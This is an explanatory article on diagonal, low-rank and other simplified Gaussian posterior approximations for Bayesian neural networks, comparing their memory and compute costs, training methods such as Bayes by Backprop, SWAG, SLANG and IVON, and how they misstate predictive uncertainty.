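# Diagonal and low-rank Gaussian posteriors in Bayesian neural networks: what they save and what they cost

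## What is a Gaussian approximation to a neural network's posterior, and what is it used for?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, where an ordinary trained network has a single value for each weight. The width of this distribution, called the posterior, reflects how uncertain the weights remain given the training data. Except in the simplest models, the posterior can't be computed exactly, so practitioners usually approximate it with a Gaussian (normal) distribution, which is defined by a mean vector and a covariance matrix. In large networks they also simplify the covariance matrix, for example by ignoring all correlations between weights. They use the approximation to put error bars on predictions, recognise unfamiliar inputs, and choose settings such as the strength of regularisation without setting data aside.

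### Averaging over weights

Write w for the vector of P weights and D for the N training examples, each an input x with a target y. The prior p(w) is a distribution over weights fixed before anyone looks at the data. It is most often a Gaussian centred on zero, which makes small weights more probable than large ones. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the observed targets if the weights were w, and running the network on the training inputs is enough to compute it. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have come in:

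p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator, p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw, is the evidence, also known as the marginal likelihood. To predict the target y* of a new input x*, one averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, w) p(w | D) dw

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) equates this average with an ensemble of infinitely many networks. In practice, one draws a modest number of weight settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and averages the networks' outputs. Ordinary training with weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) finds only the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior. The textbook *Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence* (Krause and Hübotter, 2025) points out that a prediction from the peak alone ignores uncertainty in the weights, which does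 most harm when data are scarce.

The variance of a prediction splits into two parts:

Var[y*] = E_w[ Var(y* | w) ] + Var_w( E[y* | w] )

The first part of a prediction's uncertainty is observation noise, which more data will not remove. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where the readings keep varying however many one takes. The second part comes from not knowing the weights, and it shrinks with more data. If a classifier has been trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, its uncertainty about cats shrinks after training on more photographs of cats. This second part, which excludes the noise, is the predictive variance. The split depends on the model. Krause and Hübotter note that if someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, most of the misfit ends up in the noise term.

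### Linear regression, where the answer is exact

One Bayesian model has a posterior that fits on a single line. Suppose y = wᵀx + ε, where the noise ε is Gaussian with variance σ² and the prior on w is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/α for every weight. The log-posterior is then a quadratic function of w, so the posterior is itself Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ. With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the targets in a vector y,

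Λ = XᵀX/σ² + αI,  Σ = Λ⁻¹,  μ = ΣXᵀy/σ²

Λ is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance Σ. The prior adds α to it in every direction, and each training example adds precision in the direction of its input. At a new input x*, the predictive variance is x*ᵀΣx*.

For example, if a model has two weights, σ² and α are both 1, and all ten training inputs are (1, 1), the formula gives a precision matrix with 11 in its diagonal entries and 10 in the others. Inverting it gives each weight a variance of 11/21, about 0.52, and the two weights a correlation of −10/11, about −0.91. The data constrain the sum of the weights but give no information about their difference. At the input (1, 1), the predictive variance falls from 2 under the prior to 2/21, about 0.10. At (1, −1), a direction in which there are no data, it stays at 2. The strong negative correlation allows the posterior to have low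 predictive variance at the first input and high variance at the second.

The formula still holds if we replace the inputs with fixed nonlinear features of them, such as the outputs of a trained network's last hidden layer, because the model remains linear in w. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) and *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO* (Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes, 2026) both develop their theory in this setting. It is useful because the true posterior is already Gaussian, so any discrepancy between it and the best Gaussian approximation must come from the restrictions on the covariance.

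### Why a network has no such formula

A network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights, so its log-posterior is not quadratic and the integrals above have no closed form. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, traces the difficulty to integration. One can generally write down a prior and a likelihood, and so compute the posterior at any chosen w up to a constant. That constant, the evidence, is an integral over all P weights, and averaging the predictions requires another integral of the same size. Brute force is infeasible, since trying every combination of ten values per weight in a network of only 100 weights would take 10¹⁰⁰ passes through the data.

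The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which Farquhar cites, gives some theoretical reason to expect a Gaussian shape. As the number of data points N grows, the posterior of a well-behaved parametric model approaches a Gaussian whose variance shrinks like 1/N. But the theorem applies to a fixed model with unlimited data. A modern network can have far more weights than training examples, and in that case the Gaussian is mainly a convenience.

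### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the integration problem into an optimisation problem. It searches a family of simple distributions, here Gaussians q(w) with mean m and covariance S, for the member closest to the posterior p(w). It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ log q(w) − log p(w) ], which is never negative and is zero only when q and p are the same distribution.

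At first sight this is circular, since the posterior is the thing nobody can compute. Substituting Bayes' rule into the divergence gets round the problem:

KL( q ‖ p(w | D) ) = log p(D) − { E_q[ log p(D | w) ] − KL( q ‖ p(w) ) }

The expression in braces is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term rewards weight settings that fit the data and its second penalises distance from the prior. Neither requires the posterior. Rearranged, the identity reads

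log p(D) = ELBO + KL( q ‖ p(w | D) )

The log evidence, log p(D), equals the ELBO plus the divergence from q to the posterior. The divergence cannot be negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence. With the model held fixed, log p(D) is constant, so raising the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior. Software raises the ELBO by gradient ascent. It draws standard Gaussian noise, multiplies it by a square root of S and adds m to get sample weights, then differentiates the fit to the data with respect to m and S.

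The divergence is asymmetric because it averages over q. It penalizes q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but very little for missing regions where the posterior has plenty. This is why variational inference has a reputation for understating the variance of the weights.

For linear regression the divergence has an explicit form, which Odgers and colleagues take as their starting point:

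KL = ½ [ (m − μ)ᵀΛ(m − μ) + tr(ΛS) − log det S − log det Λ − P ]

The mean m appears only in the first term, so the best choice is m = μ whatever the restriction on S. If the hyperparameters stay fixed, simplifying the covariance therefore leaves a linear model's average prediction unchanged and introduces error only in the variances. As the variances grow, tr(ΛS) increases and −log det S decreases. With no restriction on S, their sum is smallest at S = Σ, the exact posterior covariance.

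### The Laplace approximation

The other common route begins with a network that somebody has already trained in the ordinary way. Let ŵ be the trained weights, at a peak of the posterior. The slope of the log-posterior there is zero, so the first informative term in its Taylor expansion is the curvature. Keeping that term and discarding the rest gives a Gaussian:

q(w) = N( ŵ, Λ⁻¹ ),  Λ = −∇² log p(w | D) at w = ŵ

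In words, Λ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, weight decay included. The unknown constant p(D) disappears on differentiation. The method goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who published it in 1774 as a way to approximate integrals, and as *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains, statisticians use the name both for the Gaussian and for the estimate of the evidence that comes with it:

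log p(D) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) + log p(ŵ) + (P/2) log 2π − ½ log det Λ

The Laplace approximation is exact for linear regression. For a neural network, it relies on the shape of the loss at a single point, where the slope is zero and the Gaussian's curvature matches that of the loss. Krause and Hübotter warn that this Gaussian can be extremely overconfident if the posterior looks different elsewhere. The best unrestricted variational Gaussian, q, satisfies the same two conditions on average over q instead of at one point, which in their view avoids this overconfidence.

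*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) describes a second weakness of Laplace's method, which is that networks underfit severely when run with weights sampled from the Laplace Gaussian. The alternative is to replace the network with its linear approximation around ŵ. This gives a linear Gaussian model whose predictive distribution has an exact formula like the one for linear regression.

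### The evidence as a guide to hyperparameters

In practice, someone must choose the prior variance and the noise variance, which we have so far taken as given, along with other hyperparameters (settings that are not weights but shape what the model learns). The usual method is to train once per candidate value and compare results on held-out data. Another method uses the evidence, which *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) defines as the probability of generating the training data from a model whose weights are drawn at random from the prior.

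The evidence automatically favors simpler hypotheses, an effect often called Occam's razor. Lotfi and colleagues retell an example from the physicist David MacKay, in which an observer sees what looks like one block behind a tree, though it could be two blocks of equal height side by side. To put invented numbers on this, suppose a block can have any of ten heights, all equally likely. Under the one-block hypothesis, the observed picture, with the same particular height on both sides of the trunk, has probability 1/10. Under the two-block hypothesis, there are 100 equally likely pairs of heights, so the picture has probability 1/100. Both hypotheses fit the picture perfectly, but the evidence is ten times higher for one block because the two-block hypothesis spreads its probability over more possible pictures.

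With continuous weights the same effect takes the form of an Occam factor. For a single weight, the evidence is roughly the likelihood at the best fit multiplied by the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. A vague prior that the data then narrow sharply incurs a large penalty. In linear regression the trade-off is explicit:

log p(D) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log det K − (N/2) log 2π,  K = XXᵀ/α + σ²I

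Raising the prior variance 1/α improves the first term by making the targets easier to fit, but it worsens the second by enlarging the set of targets the model could have produced.

Choosing the hyperparameters that maximise the evidence is called type-II maximum likelihood, or empirical Bayes. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2026) explain in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* that a single training run can then adjust weights and hyperparameters together by gradient ascent, using all the data for training. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that this approach often finds better hyperparameters than cross-validation for Gaussian processes, a family of regression models whose evidence can be computed. According to *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021), MacKay proposed the approach for neural networks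 in 1992, using Laplace's method to estimate the evidence.

There are two reasons for doubt, and one applies even when the evidence is computed exactly. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the evidence measures how well the prior predicted the training data, whereas practitioners care how well the posterior will predict new data. A diffuse prior can give low evidence and still lead to an excellent posterior after a few examples.

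The evidence of a network is intractable, so people choose hyperparameters by maximising the ELBO instead, which equals the log evidence minus KL( q ‖ p(w | D) ). This KL gap generally changes with the hyperparameters because the posterior does, so the ELBO can peak at hyperparameters that make the posterior easy to approximate rather than those that best explain the data. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Krause and Hübotter call maximising the ELBO an adequate method of model selection. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2017 warning by David Blei and co-authors that theory does not justify selecting by a bound, but also a 2019 result by Badr-Eddine Chérief-Abdellatif that gives guarantees for doing so.

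### Scoring the approximation

In linear regression one can compare q with the exact posterior directly. In a network there is usually nothing exact to compare with, and researchers fall back on scores computed from held-out data. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p(y | x, D) over test examples, and lower is better. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11 on that example; one that gives it 0.01 scores 4.6. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ* and total variance s², the score is

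½ log(2πs²) + (y − μ*)² / (2s²)

For a given squared error, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is lowest when s² equals that error, so error bars that are too wide or too narrow raise it. But s² is the sum of predictive variance and noise variance, so a model with the wrong predictive variance can still have a fairly good NLL if its noise estimate happens to compensate.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a score for classifiers. One sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, the probability of the predicted class, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of predictions that were right:

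ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b of the n predictions fall in bin b. If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 75 right, the gap in that bin is 0.15. A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. On two equally common classes, one that always answers 50% has an ECE of zero and knows nothing, which is why papers usually report ECE next to accuracy or NLL.

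Farquhar goes further and argues that an approximation for a neural network should be judged by how well it serves a particular task, not by how close it is to the true posterior. Three tasks matter here, and an approximation can do well at one and badly at another. The first is estimating uncertainty near the training data, as at (1, 1) in the two-weight example, where the error bars should be tight because the model has evidence. The second is estimating uncertainty away from the data, as at (1, −1), where the error bars should be wide enough to warn the user. The third is choosing hyperparameters, where an error in the covariance changes the prior and noise variances that the model learns, and so affects the predictions as well as the error bars.

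## Why is the full covariance unaffordable, and what do the cheaper forms keep?

A full covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so its size grows with the square of the number of weights. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 25.6 million weights, so its full covariance would have about 6.6 × 10¹⁴ entries and take about 2.6 petabytes at four bytes per entry. Storing only half the matrix, which is enough because it is symmetric, would still take 1.3 petabytes. A diagonal covariance for the same network takes about 100 megabytes, the same as the weights.

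Computing time grows faster still. Drawing a sample or evaluating the log det S term in the KL divergence normally involves factorising the matrix, which takes about P³/3 operations. For ResNet-50 that is 5.6 × 10²¹ operations, or 65 days on a machine that sustains 10¹⁵ per second, and the factorisation must be repeated at every training step because S changes. Learning the triangular factor directly avoids this, but the factor takes up 1.3 petabytes. *SLANG* (Mishkin, Nielsen and colleagues, 2018) rules out forming or inverting the matrix once a network has millions of weights.

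Even diagonal and low-rank covariances take a lot of memory for a language model with 8 billion weights. The means take 32 gigabytes, a diagonal covariance adds another 32, and each column of a low-rank matrix adds 32 more. A rank-10 matrix plus a diagonal therefore needs 352 gigabytes on top of the means. Training needs still more, because Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every number it adjusts. Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, add that one could use the same memory for a larger ordinary network, which can predict much better.

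### The simpler forms

The low-rank forms use a matrix V with P rows and k columns, where k might be 5 or 10. Each column is a direction in which many weights vary together. A Kronecker-factored covariance works one layer at a time. For an m × n weight matrix W, it uses an m × m matrix R for the rows and an n × n matrix C for the columns, and sets the covariance of W_ij and W_kl to R_ik C_jl. The table lists how many numbers each form stores in addition to the mean, and how much arithmetic it needs, up to constant factors.

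| Covariance | Numbers stored | Cost of one sample | Cost of the log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | P(P+1)/2 | P², once factorised | P³, or P from a stored triangular factor |
| Isotropic, s²I | 1 | P | 1 |
| Diagonal, D | P | P | P |
| Low-rank plus diagonal, VVᵀ + D | (k+1)P | (k+1)P | k²P + k³ |
| Pure low-rank, VVᵀ + tiny fixed diagonal | kP | (k+1)P | k²P + k³ |
| Kronecker-factored, one m × n layer | m(m+1)/2 + n(n+1)/2 | mn(m+n) | m³ + n³ |

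A Kronecker-factored covariance can take almost as little storage as a diagonal one. A 1000 × 1000 layer needs about 5 × 10¹¹ numbers for a full covariance, 1,000,000 for a diagonal one and 1,001,000 for a Kronecker-factored one, by the parameter counts in *The k-tied Normal Distribution* (Swiatkowski, Roth and colleagues, 2020). But the Kronecker form forces every row to have the same correlations between its columns.

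For the low-rank forms the log-determinant looks like an obstacle, because VVᵀ + D is still a P × P matrix. The matrix determinant lemma reduces the problem to a k × k matrix:

log det(VVᵀ + D) = Σᵢ log dᵢ + log det(I_k + VᵀD⁻¹V)

The first term is a sum of P logarithms. Building the small matrix in the second takes about k²P operations, and its determinant takes about k³. Tomczak, Swaroop and Turner (2020), in *Efficient Low Rank Gaussian Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, use the lemma to write out the whole divergence from a Gaussian prior with variance 1/α:

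KL(q ‖ p) = ½ [ α(‖m‖² + Σᵢ dᵢ + ‖V‖²) − Σᵢ log dᵢ − log det(I_k + VᵀD⁻¹V) − P log α − P ]

Here ‖V‖² is the sum of the squared entries of V. Nothing in the formula requires a P × P matrix.

In the two-weight regression from the previous section, each weight has a posterior variance of 11/21, and their covariance is −10/21. A rank-1 part plus a diagonal represents this covariance matrix exactly, with V equal to the single column √(10/21) × (1, −1) and both entries of D equal to 1/21. By the lemma, the determinant is (1/21)² × (1 + 20) = 1/21, which agrees with direct calculation.

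The exact predictive variance was about 0.10 at the input (1, 1) and 2 at (1, −1). A diagonal covariance with variances s₁ and s₂ gives s₁ + s₂ at both inputs, so no choice of variances can match both values. A diagonal covariance can represent one weight being less certain than another, which an isotropic covariance cannot, but it cannot represent that the data constrained the sum of the weights but not their difference. A pure low-rank covariance with one column along (1, −1) can match the variance of 2, but it leaves almost none at (1, 1).

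Harvey and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has used the pure low-rank form in practice. One version of Tomczak and colleagues' method, described below, comes very close. Harvey and colleagues also analyse a slightly narrower low-rank plus diagonal form than the general one. In theirs, k chosen weights have no diagonal term, so the remaining weights are independent of one another once those k are known.

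### Low rank in the covariance or in the precision

One can apply the low-rank plus diagonal structure to the covariance or to its inverse, the precision, and the two choices keep different information. Suppose the precision is UUᵀ + D, with U of k columns. The Woodbury identity gives the corresponding covariance:

(UUᵀ + D)⁻¹ = D⁻¹ − D⁻¹U (I_k + UᵀD⁻¹U)⁻¹ UᵀD⁻¹

With a low-rank precision, the covariance is a diagonal matrix minus a rank-k term. It represents broad uncertainty that the data have reduced in k directions. A low-rank covariance, VVᵀ + D, adds variance to a diagonal matrix in k directions, which suits a posterior that is narrow in almost all directions.

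In linear regression with fewer examples than weights, the precision form has a clear advantage. The posterior precision, XᵀX/σ² + αI, is a matrix of rank at most N plus an isotropic diagonal, so N columns reproduce it exactly. If the N inputs are linearly independent, the posterior keeps its prior variance in the P − N directions orthogonal to them, and a low-rank covariance with an isotropic diagonal would need at least P − N columns to match it. The two-weight example doesn't show this difference because it has one constrained direction and one free direction, so either form needs only one column.

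Tomczak and colleagues put the low-rank part in the covariance, so q has covariance VVᵀ + σ²I. They prove that if the posterior is Gaussian, the best V captures the k directions of largest posterior variance. But they note that in some linear models, the divergence stays large for any k below P − 1, and they do not expect a small k to reduce it much in high dimensions. Since nobody knows the spectrum of a real network's posterior in advance, they choose k by experiment.

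SWAG, which Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, also puts the low-rank part in the covariance. SLANG puts it in the precision, the inverse of the covariance. Mishkin and colleagues often describe the covariance itself as low-rank plus diagonal, but their defining equation gives that form to the precision. *Bayesian Online Natural Gradient (BONG)* (Jones, Chang and Murphy, 2024) classifies the methods of Tomczak and Mishkin the same way, and groups LO-FI, a 2023 method for data that arrive one example at a time, with SLANG.

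### Other things called "rank-1" or "low-rank"

Some papers use "low-rank" to describe something other than a covariance matrix. The k-tied Normal of Swiatkowski and colleagues has a diagonal covariance, with a low-rank structure in its standard deviations. The researchers trained networks with an ordinary diagonal posterior, then arranged the standard deviations of one layer's weights in an m × n table matching the weight matrix. The table was close to a product UVᵀ, where U and V have only two or three columns. A rank-1 table explained most of its variation and a rank-2 table nearly all the rest, whereas the means showed no such pattern. The k-tied Normal imposes this structure from the start of training. It stores k(m + n) numbers for the standard deviations instead of mn, so a 1000 × 1000 layer with k = 2 needs 4,000 instead of a million.

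All correlations between weights remain zero in the k-tied Normal, and Swiatkowski and colleagues warn readers about the terminology. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) still mistakenly lists the method among those that replace a diagonal covariance with a low-rank plus diagonal one.

Dusenberry and colleagues mean something else again by "rank-1". They keep an ordinary weight matrix W with no uncertainty and multiply it, entry by entry, by a random matrix rsᵀ, where r and s are vectors:

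W′_ij = W_ij r_i s_j

Only r and s have a posterior, so a 1000 × 1000 layer has 2,000 random numbers. If r_i is 10% high, every weight in row i grows by 10%, so the weights are correlated. Their joint distribution is not Gaussian, because each weight involves a product of two random numbers. The network multiplies the layer's inputs by s, applies W, and multiplies the outputs by r. It never has to build W′, so using a different draw for each training example takes little extra compute. Having so few random numbers also makes a mixture of several Gaussians practical. For ResNet-50, ten mixture components add 0.4% to the parameter count, while an ensemble of ten networks adds 900%.

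The weight matrices themselves can also be low-rank. Toure and Stephens write each weight matrix as W = ABᵀ, where A is m × r and B is n × r, and learn a diagonal Gaussian over the entries of A and B. With r = 15, a 1000 × 1000 layer has 30,000 factor entries and needs 60,000 means and variances, compared with 2 million for a diagonal Gaussian over W. Although the factor entries are independent, weights in the same row or column of W share some of them and are therefore generally correlated.

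The saving restricts the model, because no sample of W can have rank above r. Toure and Stephens prove that the resulting posterior is singular, meaning it puts all its probability on a set of matrices with zero volume in the full weight space. It therefore has no density in that space, so they compute the KL term over A and B instead. They bound how much this restriction loses in terms of the singular values of the best unrestricted W beyond the first r, so the loss is small if these values fall off quickly.

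LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune large models, freezes each original weight matrix and trains a low-rank matrix to add to it. A Bayesian version that puts a posterior on the added matrix treats the billions of frozen weights as known exactly.

### Bayes by Backprop and the problem of noisy gradients

A small covariance is of little use unless one can train it. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* introduced Bayes by Backprop, which learns a mean m and a number ρ for each weight, with standard deviation σ = log(1 + e^ρ) so that σ stays positive. Each training step samples the weights by scaling and shifting standard Gaussian noise ε, as described earlier. For a diagonal covariance this is simply

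w = m + σ ∘ ε

where ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Writing the draw this way is the reparameterization trick. Since ε does not depend on m or σ, one can differentiate through the sample. If backpropagation gives a gradient g of the loss with respect to w, the data-fit part of the gradient is g for the mean and g ∘ ε for the standard deviation.

The method extends to other covariances, but they add computation and memory. According to Jones and colleagues, one iteration that estimates the gradient from M samples takes on the order of P³ operations for a full covariance, MP for a diagonal and k(k + M)P for low-rank plus diagonal. Even the diagonal version trains twice as many quantities as ordinary training. Adam keeps two running averages for each quantity, so the diagonal version stores 6P numbers instead of 3P.

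Noise in the gradients is a second reason to prefer simple forms, quite apart from memory. Software normally draws one set of weights and uses it for a whole minibatch (the group of examples processed in one step). An unlucky draw then disturbs the gradients of all the examples together. If the weight noise gives each of B examples a gradient variance of v and each pair a covariance of c, their average has variance

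v/B + (1 − 1/B)c

A larger minibatch shrinks the first term but leaves the second close to c. Drawing separate weights for each example would make c zero, but it would require B copies of the network.

For a fully connected layer with a diagonal covariance, the local reparametrization trick avoids sampling a separate weight matrix for each example. Each output is a sum of inputs times independent Gaussian weights, so it is also Gaussian, with mean Σᵢ xᵢm_ij and variance Σᵢ xᵢ²s_ij, where s_ij is the variance of weight W_ij. One can therefore sample the outputs directly instead of the weights. For a 1000 × 1000 layer and a minibatch of 128, this requires holding 256,000 numbers in working memory instead of 128 million.

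Tomczak and colleagues extended the trick to a low-rank plus diagonal covariance, separately for each layer. They run the input through the layer's means, then through each of the k columns of V (reshaped as a weight matrix and multiplied by a single random number), and finally through the variances. Each layer therefore needs k + 2 passes instead of one. In the example above, k = 5 would require holding 896,000 numbers in working memory.

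Convolutional layers apply the same weights at many positions in an image. This makes their outputs correlated, so the diagonal part of the trick is no longer valid, though the low-rank part still works. Tomczak and colleagues therefore fix the diagonal in ELRG-VI at a constant so small that it hardly matters. The resulting covariance is nearly pure low-rank, and they used it to train networks as large as ResNets. When the diagonal was learned, adding the low-rank part improved on a diagonal alone only in very small networks.

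The more drastic simplifications are also useful partly because they can make gradients less noisy. In the k-tied Normal, weights in the same row or column share parameters. Swiatkowski and colleagues found that this sharing made the gradients larger relative to their noise and sometimes sped up training. Dusenberry and colleagues make a similar case for rank-1 factors, which require random draws for tens of thousands of quantities instead of millions.

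### SWAG, a covariance from the path of training

SWAG avoids the ELBO altogether. It starts from a trained network and continues ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a high, constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around a region of good solutions. About once per epoch (a pass through the training data), it updates a running average of the weights and another of their squares. It also stores the difference between the current weights and their running average, and keeps the last k of these differences as the columns of a matrix A. The covariance at the end is

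S = ½ [ D + AAᵀ/(k − 1) ]

where D holds the variance of each weight along the path. The factor ½ is there because both terms include those variances. A sample takes P + k random numbers:

w = m + D^½ z₁/√2 + A z₂/√(2(k − 1))

SWAG stores k + 2 numbers per weight, including the mean. For ResNet-50 with k = 20, that is about 2.3 gigabytes, none of which has to be in GPU memory during training. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) gives the same count for a version that applies SWAG to one small r × r matrix per adapted layer, where storing k + 2 numbers per weight takes very little memory.

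In an earlier theory, the path of SGD has the same shape as the posterior under certain assumptions. Maddox and colleagues show that these assumptions fail for deep networks, so the match has to be tested empirically. They still found that the posterior was roughly Gaussian in the few directions along which SGD had moved, and that SWAG matched it well there. This evidence does not cover the millions of directions in which SGD hardly moved.

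### Natural gradients and SLANG

SLANG and IVON, the optimiser described below, belong to a family of methods that update the precision instead of the standard deviations. They follow the natural gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient to take account of how much a change in the parameters alters the distribution. For a full Gaussian, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing*, write the updates as

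S⁻¹ ← (1 − ρ)S⁻¹ + ρ E_q[∇²ℓ]

m ← m − ρ S E_q[∇ℓ]

where ℓ is the training loss with weight decay included and ρ is now a step size. The precision is a running average of the loss's curvature, and the mean takes a Newton step, which is short in directions of high curvature. Khan (2025), in *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes*, shows that when the exact posterior belongs to the family, as in linear regression, one such update with ρ = 1 finds it from any starting point. He also argues that every gradient-based variational method has to solve the same equation in the end, so those that ignore the rescaling should converge more slowly.

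SLANG makes the precision update affordable by keeping it in the form UUᵀ + D. Each step goes as follows.

1. Draw a sample of the weights, using the Woodbury identity to avoid any P × P matrix.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each of the M examples in the minibatch. The outer products of these gradients stand in for the curvature.
3. Combine them with the old UUᵀ, which gives a matrix of rank at most k + M, and keep only its k leading eigenvectors as the new U.
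4. Adjust D so that the diagonal of the precision is the same as it would have been without the truncation.
5. Update the mean, again with the Woodbury identity.

SLANG's time and memory requirements both grow linearly with P, but the separate gradients for each example can take more memory than the covariance. For ResNet-50 with k = 10, U takes about 1 gigabyte, whereas the individual gradients for a minibatch of 128 take 13 gigabytes. SLANG also needs a modified version of backpropagation, because the standard version returns only the average gradient over the minibatch.

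### IVON

IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) restricts the same natural-gradient updates to a diagonal covariance and does not need individual gradients. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) present it as a replacement for Adam in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* and use it to train GPT-2, an early large language model, from scratch. It keeps three numbers per weight: the mean m, an average gradient g and an average curvature h. The standard deviation is computed from h. The user sets a learning rate α, a weight decay δ, two averaging rates β₁ and β₂, and a number λ, normally equal to N. All operations below are entry by entry.

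1. Draw w = m + σε and compute the minibatch gradient ĝ at w.
2. Estimate the curvature: ĥ = ĝ(w − m)/σ².
3. Update the average gradient: g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ.
4. Update the average curvature: h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ).
5. Move the mean: m ← m − α(ḡ + δm)/(h + δ), where ḡ = g/(1 − β₁ᵗ) corrects for g having started at zero, and t counts the steps.
6. Reset the standard deviation: σ ← 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

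The curvature estimate in line 2 replaces the step that took the most computation in earlier methods. For a single weight with loss ½a(w − c)², the curvature is a and the gradient at w is a(w − c). Multiplying this gradient by (w − m)/σ² and averaging over draws of w gives exactly a. Since w − m = σε, the estimate is the product g ∘ ε from Bayes by Backprop divided by σ, so it needs no second backward pass. IVON's predecessor VOGN, on which SLANG builds, squared each example's gradient separately, because gradients of opposite sign would cancel if the minibatch were averaged first.

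A single estimate ĥ can be negative, and a negative h + δ would make the standard deviation in line 6 meaningless. The last term in line 4 prevents this. With x = (1 − β₂)(ĥ − h)/(h + δ), the line becomes

h + δ ← (h + δ)(1 + x + x²/2)

The second bracket is never less than ½, so h + δ can at most halve in one step and always stays positive.

Adam is almost the same as IVON in structure. Both store three numbers per weight, the weight itself and two running averages, and run one forward and one backward pass per step. But Adam averages squared gradients where IVON averages ĥ, and divides by the square root of that average. IVON also makes a random draw for each weight and does a few more multiplications.

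Shen and colleagues describe IVON's computing requirements as nearly identical to Adam's. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026), which uses IVON in reinforcement learning, reports running times only slightly longer than those of AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and attributes the difference mainly to how the software draws samples. It also sets λ by hand to control how widely the model explores, since a smaller λ makes σ larger.

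IVON does not always train reliably. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested it on a network of 83 weights with 200 training examples. Even with the best settings from an exhaustive search, IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds, while the competing method gave a usable posterior on all 20. IVON's best run fit the training data better, with an NLL of −0.31 against −0.16 for the competing method. IVON was designed for a very different setting from this small network trained without minibatches, so the result is weak evidence about large models, but it is a reason to check several seeds when using IVON on small ones.

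## Do these approximations make predictions too confident or too cautious?

In linear regression with fixed hyperparameters, the exact posterior is available for comparison, and only the approximation's variances can be wrong. A diagonal covariance makes individual weights look more certain than they are, but its predictions are, on average, too cautious at inputs like the training data and too confident at inputs unlike them. Adding low-rank columns to the diagonal does not make predictions too confident on the training data, but using a low-rank covariance without the diagonal does.

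### The best diagonal covariance

With m = μ, the divergence given in the first section reduces to

KL = ½ [ tr(ΛS) − log det S − log det Λ − P ]

Suppose S is diagonal with entries s₁, …, s_P. Then tr(ΛS) involves only the diagonal of the precision matrix, and the part of the divergence that depends on s_r is ½(Λ_rr s_r − log s_r). Its derivative is zero at

s_r = 1/Λ_rr

In a Gaussian, 1/Λ_rr is the variance of weight r when the exact values of all the other weights are known. The true variance Σ_rr also includes the uncertainty about weight r that comes from not knowing the other weights, so it is larger unless weight r is uncorrelated with them.

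In the two-weight regression of the first section, the precision matrix has 11 on its diagonal and 10 elsewhere. The best diagonal variance is therefore 1/11 for each weight, about 0.09, whereas the true variance is 0.52. The diagonal approximation gives a predictive variance of 0.18 at both (1, 1), where all the data lie, and (1, −1). The exact posterior gives 0.10 at (1, 1) and 2 at (1, −1).

Substituting the best variances into the divergence gives the evidence gap, the amount by which the ELBO falls short of the log evidence:

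log p(D) − ELBO = ½ ( Σ_r log Λ_rr − log det Λ )

This gap is never negative because, by Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of a positive definite matrix cannot exceed the product of its diagonal entries. It is zero only if the matrix is diagonal, so any correlation in the posterior makes it positive. In the two-weight regression it is 0.88 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so the ELBO understates the evidence by a factor of 2.4.

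### Weight variances that are too small

The traditional criticism of diagonal Gaussians is that they are overconfident. Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, call the underlying tendency the compactness of variational inference. In the time series models they studied, it stopped uncertainty from carrying over from one time step to the next, and the reported uncertainty could be smallest where the approximation was poorest. Mishkin and colleagues found something similar when they compared several approximations with a full Gaussian on USPS, a set of handwritten digits. The means agreed closely for all methods, but the diagonal approximation heavily underestimated the variances, while their own method, SLANG, did not.

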